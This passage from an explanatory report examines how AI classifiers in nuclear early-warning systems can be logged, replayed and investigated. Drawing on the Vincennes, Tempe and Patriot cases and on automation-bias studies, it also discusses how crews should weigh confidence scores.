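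The tapes also helped to explain why the crew took the airliner for an F-14. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio signal with a code. The recorded track contained only a civil code, but an operator had reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Because the tapes included button presses, investigators could see that the operator had selected the airliner at take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. During that time the equipment kept sending signals to the area around the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. Investigators never identified the aircraft that sent the military code.

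It was also unclear why one sailor kept reporting a descent when his own console should have shown a climb. The investigators suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. They also thought he might have confused altitude with range, or called out falling ranges that others heard as altitudes.

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy historian's account, gives a different explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he received correct information about the jet instead of the airliner. This account fits an entry in the official timeline, which shows that an operator briefly selected 4474 about two minutes before the missiles were launched, and the system returned an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots.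 Two of the crew remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, but its recorded speed was about 380 knots.

A record of the captain's console might have settled the matter, but analysts could not extract data from the display system. US Department of Defense investigators therefore could not determine what the captain and two senior officers had done at their consoles. They relied mainly on testimony for what people said over the ship's internal circuits. Cox's explanation is plausible and accounts for the remembered speed, but the surviving record cannot confirm it.

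### The Tempe log

Thirty years later, investigators had a much fuller record of software that did classify objects. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software had classified her. The car used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

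| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
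| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

On the video, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. The log shows that the radar had detected her more than three seconds before she became visible, which ruled out the most obvious explanation, that the sensors had missed her in the dark.

The software failed to predict where she was going. Whenever its classification of her changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. An inward-facing camera showed that the operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

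The NTSB found that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. That explains the missing label, but not why the software switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". The published timeline lists labels without scores, so readers cannot tell how close each decision was. At 0.2 seconds before impact, the software made a plan to slow the car, and at 0.02 seconds the operator took the wheel. Because of a slight communication delay, investigators could not establish whether the car had started to slow by then.

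The NTSB depended on Uber for a summary of the data and a playback of the sensor recordings. It checked the car's speed and movement against Volvo's own recorders, which agreed, but it had no similar way to check the classifications.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the exact software version and notes that technicians had calibrated the sensors five days before the crash. It also describes a later test in which Uber ran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018. By Uber's account, the new version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is good evidence that the changes would have helped in this case, although Uber ran the test itself. It is weak evidence about the original cause, because Uber had changed several parts of the software at once.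 To find the cause, engineers would have to run the recorded data through the old version, changing one part of the input at a time.

### Why a replay can differ from the original

Even with the same input and the same parameters, a network may not produce exactly the same score twice. Computers round most fractions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Imagine a machine that keeps four significant digits. If it adds 4 to 10,000, it rounds the result back to 10,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 10,000, it gets 10,008 and rounds that to 10,010.

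Real processors keep more digits, but a network may perform billions of additions. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) explains that the hardware and software running the network together determine the order of these additions, so the network's designer does not control it. The chip maker NVIDIA warns in the documentation for its neural-network library that no routine guarantees identical bits across its chip designs. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) cites earlier work in which outputs sometimes differed even within a single platform. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes one operation that gave the same result in all 10,000 runs on NVIDIA hardware but three different results on AMD hardware.

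The rest of the workload can also affect the result, because chips often process several inputs as a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tested NVIDIA's standard library for multiplying matrices at twelve batch sizes. At all eleven sizes above one, the result for the same input differed from the result when that input was processed alone. In a warning system, the number of other tracks awaiting a score could therefore change the last digits of a track's score.

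A small numerical difference usually would not matter. If the threshold is 0.9, a score of 0.953 raises an alarm whether or not its sixth digit changes. But if a score of 0.9000004 becomes 0.8999996, the alarm is no longer raised. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about medical images, where a numerical difference is harmless when one class leads by a wide margin but can change the result when the margin is narrow.

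Small differences can also grow if the output affects later inputs. A language model, for example, adds each word it produces to its next input, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites one whose accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points with batch size and the number and generation of chips. Similarly, in tracking software, one detection that falls just below the threshold can break a track and change everything the classifier receives afterwards. Investigators should therefore compare the replayed scores with the originals frame by frame, rather than only checking whether the alarm sounds again.

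Exact replay is possible under controlled conditions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) obtained identical outputs from language models by fixing the chip model, the software versions, the number format and the division of work among chips. An early-warning system should record all of these, along with which inputs were processed together in a batch, and its owners should keep a spare computer of the same type.

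Engineers can also force the chip to add numbers in a fixed order. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* reports that one method of doing this reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20 per cent, while *Accelerating the Mitigation* reports a slowdown of 2 to 9 per cent at a batch size of 32 on two of the three chips tested. The Space Force's figure for potential missile events is 6,500 a month, or about nine an hour. Software that scored only those events would easily keep up despite either slowdown, but a network that examined every infrared frame would have less time to spare.

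Larger mismatches come from hidden state, the information that the software carries over from earlier frames. With hidden state, the score at time *t* is *s*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁; *θ*), where *x*ₜ is the current frame, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the stored state and *θ* is the network's parameters. In Tempe, the software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle at both 4.2 and 3.9 seconds before impact, but predicted different paths because it had no history for her at the earlier time. A replay that started at 3.9 seconds with an empty memory would not reproduce the prediction the software made then.

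A replay may need to go back much further than that. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and its tracking error grew the longer it ran. If engineers had fed the last few minutes of radar data into a freshly started Patriot, the error would probably have been too small to notice. A warning system should therefore save its full internal state at regular intervals, so that a replay can start from a saved state.

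Retraining can remove the evidence altogether. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for ONR, Britain's civil nuclear regulator, distinguishes systems that learn only before deployment from systems that continue to learn in use. If a continuously learning system raises a false alarm on Monday, its parameters may be different by Tuesday. A system that learns only before deployment is safer in this respect, but engineers may still overwrite the faulty version with a corrected one. Saving storage space is a poor reason to do so, because a network with ten million parameters, at four bytes each, takes up only 40 megabytes.

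### How much to keep

Raw frames take up far more space than anything else. As an illustration, consider an imaginary infrared sensor with 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, two bytes per pixel and ten frames a second:

- One frame: 2,048 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 8.4 megabytes
- One second: 8.4 megabytes × 10 ≈ 84 megabytes
- One day: 84 megabytes × 86,400 ≈ 7.2 terabytes
- One year: 7.2 terabytes × 365 ≈ 2.6 petabytes

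Ten such sensors would produce about 26 petabytes a year. A government could pay to store that much, but securing it would be harder, because anyone who obtained the archive could learn what the satellites can and cannot detect.

Keeping frames only when there is an alarm would save most of this space, but it would leave nothing to examine if the system missed a missile. The system could instead keep ten minutes of frames for every event the software considers, whether or not it raises an alarm. At 6,500 events a month this would save almost nothing, because the recordings would add up to 65,000 minutes and a 30-day month has only 43,200. Cropping each recording to 256 × 256 pixels would reduce the total to about 5 terabytes a month, but the crop might leave out the sunlit cloud bank that explained the false alarm.

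Measurements and scores take up very little space. If the software stores 50 measurements and a score for each track ten times a second for ten minutes, at four bytes per number, 6,500 tracks need only about 8 gigabytes. It is probably best to keep these numbers permanently for every track, and to keep all the raw frames for a fixed period, such as 30 days (about 217 terabytes for the imaginary sensor). After that, the system could keep only the frames for alarms, for cases where radar and infrared disagreed, and for a sample of rejected tracks. The fixed period has to be longer than it usually takes to learn of a missed launch from another source.

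The sample is useful for studying common mistakes but gives weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose the software rejects 5,200 tracks in a month and 28 are real missiles. A random 10 per cent sample would contain none of the 28 about one time in twenty, since 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05. A sample with no missiles therefore can't rule out a few missed ones, especially since the Space Force's figures imply only five or six real launches a month. Reviewers would do better to add every track that scored just below the threshold and every track that matches a launch reported elsewhere.

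The recorder can fail. Uber's software was designed to hand control back to the operator if it had a problem recording data. A warning system can't stop monitoring for missiles because a disk is full, so it should alert the crew and keep running.

### Rules on logging

Few legal requirements to keep such records apply to military systems. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers of frontier AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but an infrared classifier would almost certainly be too small to count as a frontier model. Incident reports also can't replace recordings, because someone has to notice an incident before reporting it.

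No public rule appears to specify what a nuclear early-warning system must log. Armed forces can require logs by contract, and the Defense Innovation Unit's 2026 request for a threat-fusion system included several years of stored data. To make replay possible, a contract would have to specify which data to store, because "stored data" could mean anything from raw frames and saved internal states to a list of past alarms.

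## Judging a warning in the minutes available

An investigator can spend weeks on a replay, but a warning crew has about three minutes before it must state its confidence. Nobody can work out in that time why a neural network gave a track a high score. The crew can still judge how much weight the score deserves, mostly through checks that do not involve the network.

| Question | Where the crew can look | What it might reveal |
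|---|---|---|
| Is the sensor healthy? | Status readings for the sensor and its links; displays at other command posts | A fault, such as the failing chip of 1980 |
| Is this test data? | The exercise schedule; data taken directly from the sensors | A simulated attack on the live display, as in 1979 |
| Does a second sensor agree? | Radar, once a missile would be in its view | Something that misleads only one kind of sensor, such as sunlight on cloud |
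| Does the pattern fit a plausible attack? | The number of missiles, their launch sites and targets, and the political situation | An isolated launch or a false alarm |
| How reliable is the stated confidence? | The software's record at that score and on similar inputs | A score that means little |

A crew can quickly check for a fault or an exercise, and either can completely explain a warning, so it makes sense to start there. If the crew finds a fault, missiles could still be coming, but the crew knows to ignore the affected display and look directly at the other sensors.

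Checking with radar takes longer, because in Blair's timeline a missile takes ten to fifteen minutes to come into a radar's view. Until then, a radar that detects nothing is not evidence against an attack, and the crew has to make its first report before that point. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) gives missile flight times of eight to 35 minutes, so the fastest missile could land before the president's briefing had begun.

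The pattern of the reported attack was one of Petrov's reasons for doubting the 1983 warning. The network's confidence comes last because it depends on the component whose output is in doubt.

### Why most alarms are false

At the rates Sodders reported, the Space Force's false-track software would still leave 240 false tracks for each real one, so a track on the screen would have a 1 in 241 chance of being real. To raise that chance to one half, the software would have to remove 1,199 of every 1,200 false tracks, or 99.92 per cent. Better satellites may make this harder. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

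Even a real missile is rarely part of a nuclear attack, since most launches are tests or belong to distant wars. The chance that an alarm means an attack is therefore much lower than the chance that it means a missile. Bayes' rule shows how evidence changes that chance:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (probability of the alarm if there is an attack ÷ probability of the alarm if there is none)

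Suppose, with invented figures, that there is one attack for every 100,000 harmless occasions. An infrared system raises an alarm in 99 per cent of attacks and on 0.1 per cent of harmless occasions. An independent radar raises one in 95 per cent of attacks and on 1 per cent of harmless occasions. The table scales these figures up to 1,000 attacks.

| | Attacks | Harmless occasions | Chance of an attack |
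|---|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 1,000 | 100,000,000 | 0.001% |
| After an infrared alarm | 990 | 100,000 | About 1% |
| After a radar alarm as well | 940 | 1,000 | About 48% |

The infrared alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, but an attack is still very improbable. With both the infrared and radar alarms, the odds are roughly even. If the radar stays silent when it should have detected a missile, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 2,000.

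The same calculation can include the pattern of the attack. Suppose one real attack in a hundred would begin with only a handful of missiles, but half of all false alarms would look like that. A report of five missiles then multiplies the odds of a real attack by 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02, and the 48 per cent falls to about 2 per cent.

The chance that a warning is real depends heavily on the starting odds of an attack, which no sensor can supply. If a crisis raised those odds to one attack for every 1,000 harmless occasions, the infrared alarm alone would imply about a 50 per cent chance of attack, and both alarms together 99 per cent. Readings that leave room for doubt in a quiet month would therefore justify near-certainty in a tense one. A crew can also count the tension twice. If a fusion model has already used alarming intelligence reports to calculate its score, an officer who raises the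 starting odds because of those reports will be far too confident.

### Two sensors, one model

The 48 per cent figure depends on the radar and infrared systems making errors independently. But one network might process both feeds, and its training might have led it to report a missile whenever something bright appears over a known missile field, almost regardless of the radar data. The radar display would then repeat the infrared system's mistake.

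Let *c* be the share of false infrared alarms in which this common error also causes a radar alarm. In the rest, the radar gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, as before. The probability of a radar alarm after a false infrared alarm is then *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.01. If the radar's detection rate stays at 95 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Share of false infrared alarms repeated by the common error | Chance of an attack after both alarms |
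|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 50% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 1.0% |

When the common error is 90 per cent, the second alarm adds almost nothing to the 1 per cent probability the crew had after the first. The drop at the top of the table may matter more in practice, because a common error of only 1 per cent removes a third of the apparent certainty and would be very hard to find in testing.

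People are poor at discounting this kind of agreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. An AI model assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. The researchers selected the cars so that the combined advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two partial assessments agreed, so agreement was not a sign of correctness. Participants who saw the partial assessments accepted right advice more often than those who did not (74.7 per cent of the time against 69.8) and overruled wrong advice less often (35.8 per cent against 41.9). Agreement made them more willing to follow the advice, but disagreement did not change what they did.

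Used cars are very different from missiles, and a trained crew might do better. But the experiment qualifies the case for giving infrared and radar separate displays, because these preserve the cross-check only if separate software produces them. If the same software produces both, one error can look like two confirmations.

A crew can keep its judgment independent by assessing the sensor data before it sees the software's label. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure of this kind on ten existing datasets for tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. A person and an AI system judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who had received AI advice. But when the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because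 people working alone often made the same mistake as the AI. An officer and a network may both mistake a cloud for a missile plume. The procedure would probably improve the sorting of routine tracks, but in a nuclear warning the rare shared mistake matters more than average accuracy.

### What a score of 0.99 means

The Defense Innovation Unit wants a confidence score with each alert. Such a score is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. Of all the tracks that score 0.9, nine in ten should be real. To test this, engineers group past tracks by score and compare the average score in each group with the share of tracks that were real. If 200 of the 1,000 tracks that scored 0.99 were false, the system is badly overconfident, because only ten should have been.

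A system can pass this test in the laboratory and fail in use because the base rate has changed. Real missiles are rare, so engineers may train a network on equal numbers of real and false tracks. A calibrated score of 0.99 there means odds of 99 to 1 that a track is real. If false tracks outnumber real ones by 1,200 to 1 in use, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 1,200, or a chance of about 8 per cent. Engineers can correct the score if they know the true ratio, but public figures range from roughly ten to 1,200 false events for every real one, depending on what is counted. At ten to one, the corrected chance would be 91 per cent.

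This correction does not solve the problem of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Many networks calculate their final score as *s* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), where *z* is a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers compute. A *z* of 4.6 gives a score of 0.99, and a *z* of 9.2 gives 0.9999. If brighter tracks in the training data were more often missiles, so that brightness raises *z*, a reflection twice as bright as any missile in that data might score 0.9999. The formula has no term for how far an input lies from the training examples, so the score can be highest for inputs unlike any of them.

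Software can separately measure how much a track differs from anything in the training data and warn the crew when the difference is large. This would help with an unusually bright reflection, but not with an unfamiliar object whose measured features look ordinary.

Nobody can check the score's calibration directly for nuclear attacks, because there are no examples. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that data from nuclear crises are scarce and differ from peacetime data, so a model trained on other situations may misinterpret what it receives. In a crisis, armies might disperse their launchers, jam radars or fire conventional missiles from new places. A good record over thousands of peacetime tracks would be weak evidence of the score's reliability under those conditions.

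### How readily people accept a machine's answer

A crew may trust the software too much even if engineers warn them about these limits. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

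Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because their measure counts changes to the right answer and changes to the wrong one alike. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to advice.

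In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those with right advice, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent. Both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of trials.

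Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped the cadets. That is plausible, but the cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against the public's 52 per cent, and someone who can see the right answer needs less advice. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were more familiar. The experiment could not show whether cadets would notice a threat that the software had failed to report.

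Experts can judge much less accurately when a system they have come to trust is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a smaller benefit of experience in a different field. When an AI label was wrong, tutors made errors 66 per cent of the time and lay participants 75.5 per cent.

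A warning crew's situation is more like the mammogram experiment than the aircraft task. A crew whose software correctly labels hundreds of reflections a week has far more reason to trust it than the radiologists had after ten mammograms.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft on their own side. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. The Patriot software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and reported a ballistic missile in the second case. According to Horowitz and Kahn, failures in automated tracking and in the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft combined with human failures, including a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine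 Age of Warfare*, blames naive trust in the system and poor preparation of its operators.

The British military inquiry into the loss of the Tornado supports that criticism of the training. Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent too little time on recognising false alarms. But the inquiry also found that the crew had only about a minute to decide, and that the battery lacked the communications equipment to get a wider picture of the airspace. Without a second source of information, even a sceptical officer would have had little to check the classification against, and waiting would have risked the battery if the missile was real.

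The *Vincennes* accident has been used to support opposite conclusions about automation. Kania cites it as a case of too much trust, while Kahn and colleagues cite it as a case of too little, because the crew rejected correct information from the Aegis system. The ship's tapes fit the second account better, although Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no such identification to overrule.

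### Whether explanations help

Many experiments have tested whether showing people why the software gave its answer corrects misplaced trust, with mixed results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It reported differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

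In two tasks from one of those experiments, people working with the AI outperformed it only when they were already better at the task. In identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In classifying birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the machine. If so, a crew that is worse than the software at recognising plumes will gain little from second-guessing its image analysis, and should concentrate on information the software does not have, such as an exercise schedule or data from a separate radar.

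Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, using AI agents to find and read them. The overall pattern was the same (*g* = 0.53 and −0.35), but this time experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone. This finding is exploratory, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. It also does not show that people caught more errors, because someone who accepts every answer from a good model will improve on their own performance without catching any.

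Other experiments have directly measured how often people catch errors. Mishra and colleagues found that written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but people overruled wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent). *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether it was right or wrong.

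Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the benefit of explanations depends on the task. In their first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0 per cent of the time alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. In a later study, 80 people answered questions from a law-school entrance test, and written explanations from a language model helped more. When the AI was wrong, participants found the right answer 27.5 per cent of the time if they saw only the AI's answer, and 47.5 per cent if they also saw the explanation. With explanations, they also accepted more of the AI's correct answers.

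A likely reason is that people can check a written argument against the question line by line and notice where it fails, which they can't do with a visual pattern. Recognising a missile plume in an infrared image is closer to the visual puzzles, so the encouraging result may not carry over to a warning crew. Even with explanations, participants in the logic study left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected, and they were not under the pressure of a possible nuclear attack.

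*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also suggests giving people evidence they can check. It compared two aids for judging an AI's answers about documents. Explanations from a language model increased people's reliance on the answers and were associated with poorer error detection, while passages from the source documents reduced reliance, sometimes too much. In a warning centre, the equivalent of those passages would be the infrared frames and radar returns themselves.

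Practice with feedback may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. When people saw explanations but never learned whether their answers were right, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people did learn whether they were right, the two together tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.3), although this rests on only 24 results and the margin of error includes zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so the comparison does not prove that feedback caused the difference.

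Warning crews could get this kind of feedback on test launches and reflections, because someone can usually establish afterwards what they were, but they will never get it on nuclear attacks. Time pressure is a further obstacle. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones, but it also links over-reliance to reassuring explanations and hurried decisions. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed experiments on showing operators how a military decision aid works and found inconsistent effects on performance.

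### Using AI to dismiss false alarms

Some writers think AI could make a mistaken nuclear response less likely. Sankaran proposes an algorithm that would generate arguments that an alarm is false when everyone fears an attack. Developers would train it on past false alerts, and it would examine aspects of a warning that the sensors do not cover. The argument is persuasive because officers have had to find innocent explanations under extreme stress, and the next officer may not think of one.

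Messmer argues that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports a similar argument, that more accurate and timely warning could be stabilising. The stage where software sorts the first detections lasts only about three minutes, so faster analysis there could save little time. More accurate sorting could matter more, because it could keep a false alarm from reaching the president.

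The training data is a serious problem for Sankaran's proposal because every past warning of a nuclear missile attack has been false. An algorithm trained only on those warnings could achieve a perfect score by dismissing every alarm. Developers would have to add simulated attacks, and nobody could be sure that a real one would resemble them. Automation bias might also lead a crew used to hearing that alarms are false to accept a wrong dismissal of a real attack.

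A more modest aid would search for particular harmless causes and show the crew the evidence. It could calculate whether sunlight was reflecting off high cloud towards the satellite, whether a known satellite was falling out of orbit, or whether a track matched an announced launch. In 1995 such a search could have found Norway's notice of its research rocket, if someone had entered it into the system. Much of this needs only a database and some geometry, and an officer can check the result without trusting a learned score. The crew would still have to treat a match as evidence rather than proof of a false alarm, because an enemy could choose to launch when the sun was in position to cause such a reflection.

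## Tracing an unexpected reaction to its source

After the event, investigators establish what was physically there, replay the recorded input, and change one element of the system at a time to see which changes alter the output. This can show fairly quickly what the network reacted to. It is harder to work out why the network had learned to react that way, because several causes can leave the same traces.

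### One change at a time

Before examining the network, investigators compare the raw infrared frames with weather-satellite images, calculate the sun's position, and look for a matching radar track or launch notice. If a second satellite recorded a bright spot at the same place and time, a sensor fault is very unlikely. If it recorded nothing, investigators still can't tell whether the sensor was faulty, because a reflection may reach one satellite and miss another.

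Next, the investigators replay the event without changing anything. If the log shows a score of 0.93 and the replay gives 0.71, they have not reproduced the event. Whatever is missing from the replay, such as the software's memory of earlier frames, may be part of the cause. Once the scores match, they can start making changes.

| Element | What to change | What a different output would suggest |
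|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Use another satellite's frames of the same scene | Noise or a fault in one sensor contributed |
| Calibration | Apply the files from before or after the event | The software misjudged the object's brightness |
| Preprocessing | Replace one step, such as background subtraction | That step created or exaggerated the misleading feature |
| Model version | Run the previous version on the same input | Retraining changed how the network scores this input |
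| Threshold | Keep the score and vary the alarm setting | The alarm depended on the setting |
| Fusion step | Feed in each sensor's data separately | One sensor, or the way the software combined them, produced the alarm |
| Display | Send the recorded result to a test console | The screen showed something other than the software's result |

Everything else has to stay the same during each test, which was not the case in Uber's rerun of the Tempe recordings.

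If changing an element changes the output, that element influenced the result, but it may not be faulty. For example, engineers can make any alarm disappear by raising the threshold far enough. To judge whether an influence is abnormal, investigators can test the same change on a few hundred events that the software handled correctly. If a new calibration file moves most of those scores by 0.01 but moves the score of the event under investigation by 0.4, the calibration is worth examining more closely.

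### A worked example

Imagine that an infrared satellite detects a small bright object at the edge of a high cloud bank. The network gives the track a score of 0.93, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.85, so the system raises an alarm. Radar finds nothing, no missile arrives, and weather images confirm that the cloud was there. The investigators then run four tests. The table gives each score *s* and its odds, *s*/(1 − *s*).

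| Run | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Original event | 0.93 | 13.3 to 1 |
| Unchanged replay | 0.93 | 13.3 to 1 |
| New calibration | 0.92 | 11.5 to 1 |
| Object removed | 0.90 | 9 to 1 |
| Background changed, object kept | 0.12 | 0.14 to 1 |

The matching replay makes a passing computer error unlikely, and the new calibration hardly matters. Removing the object divides the odds by about 1.5, while changing the background divides them by about 97. The network therefore reacted to the background, and the system would have raised the alarm even without the object.

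The investigators still don't know which property of the background was responsible. The replacement scene may differ from the original in brightness, texture, location and the shape of the cloud edge. The swap may also have lowered the score by introducing an artifact, such as a visible seam around the object. The investigators should try several backgrounds, including other cloud edges. As a control, they should also cut out the original background and paste it back in, which ought to leave the score near 0.93.

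The score of 0.12 is also correct, because the object was not a missile. These tests therefore don't show how the network would score a real plume in front of the same cloud.

To find out why the network came to treat this cloud as a sign of a missile, investigators have to search the training data for similar scenes. If cloud edges appear in many recordings of real launches and few recordings of harmless scenes, the network probably learned to use them as a shortcut. If the training data contain hardly any cloud edges, distribution shift is more likely. If analysts mistakenly labeled several sunlit clouds as missiles, the network may have learned the error from those labels.

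### Telling the candidate causes apart

| Candidate cause | What it looks like in the data | Test that helps to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | The bright spot stays on the same pixels as the scene moves | Compare another sensor, and calibration frames from before and after |
| Unusual but real stimulus | Other sensors confirm an object that resembles a missile | Show experts the raw frames without the score or the outcome |
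| Distribution shift | Errors rise for a whole group of inputs, such as one season or one new satellite | Compare that group with the training data, and count errors on its other events |
| Shortcut | The score follows something other than the object | Add the suspected feature to harmless scenes and remove it from recorded launches |
| Wrong labels | Similar training examples carry the wrong answer | Have analysts label them again without seeing the old labels, then retrain |
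| Badly set threshold | The score is close to the threshold, and most tracks with that score are false | Apply other settings to past events and count false alarms and missed missiles |
| Deliberate deception | It can resemble any of the others | Look for evidence of tampering or intent outside the network |

No single test is enough, because two different causes can produce the same result. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a robot spacecraft that navigates by camera. The method predicts how each possible fault would affect a set of tests, then compares these predictions with the actual results. An investigation of an early-warning system could do the same. A faulty pixel and a sunlit cloud both make a bright spot, but only the cloud should appear in the weather images and move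 with the scene.

A bad threshold is the easiest cause to check, because changing the threshold doesn't change the score. If the alarm in the example had scored 0.86, just above the threshold, a slightly higher setting would have prevented it. But *Boosting Infrared Small Target Detection via Logit-Domain Contrast and Adaptive Shape Refinement* (2026) reports that the most persistent false alarms in infrared images usually come from background regions with extremely high scores. A threshold high enough to exclude them would probably exclude many real targets too. When investigators compare two networks, they should set both to the same false-alarm rate, because a score of 0.5 from one may not mean the same as 0.5 from the other network. *From Points to Targets* (2026) tests infrared detectors both at the default threshold of 0.5 and at a fixed limit on false alarms.

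Wrong labels are harder to find because there is no record of what the network learned from each example. The Space Force's false-track software learned from logs of past operations, so its training could have included any mistakes the crews made in those logs. Some cases have no obvious label. An alert about a research rocket like the one Norway launched in 1995 would be correct as a detection of a rocket but false as a warning of an attack, and analysts might well disagree on how to label it.

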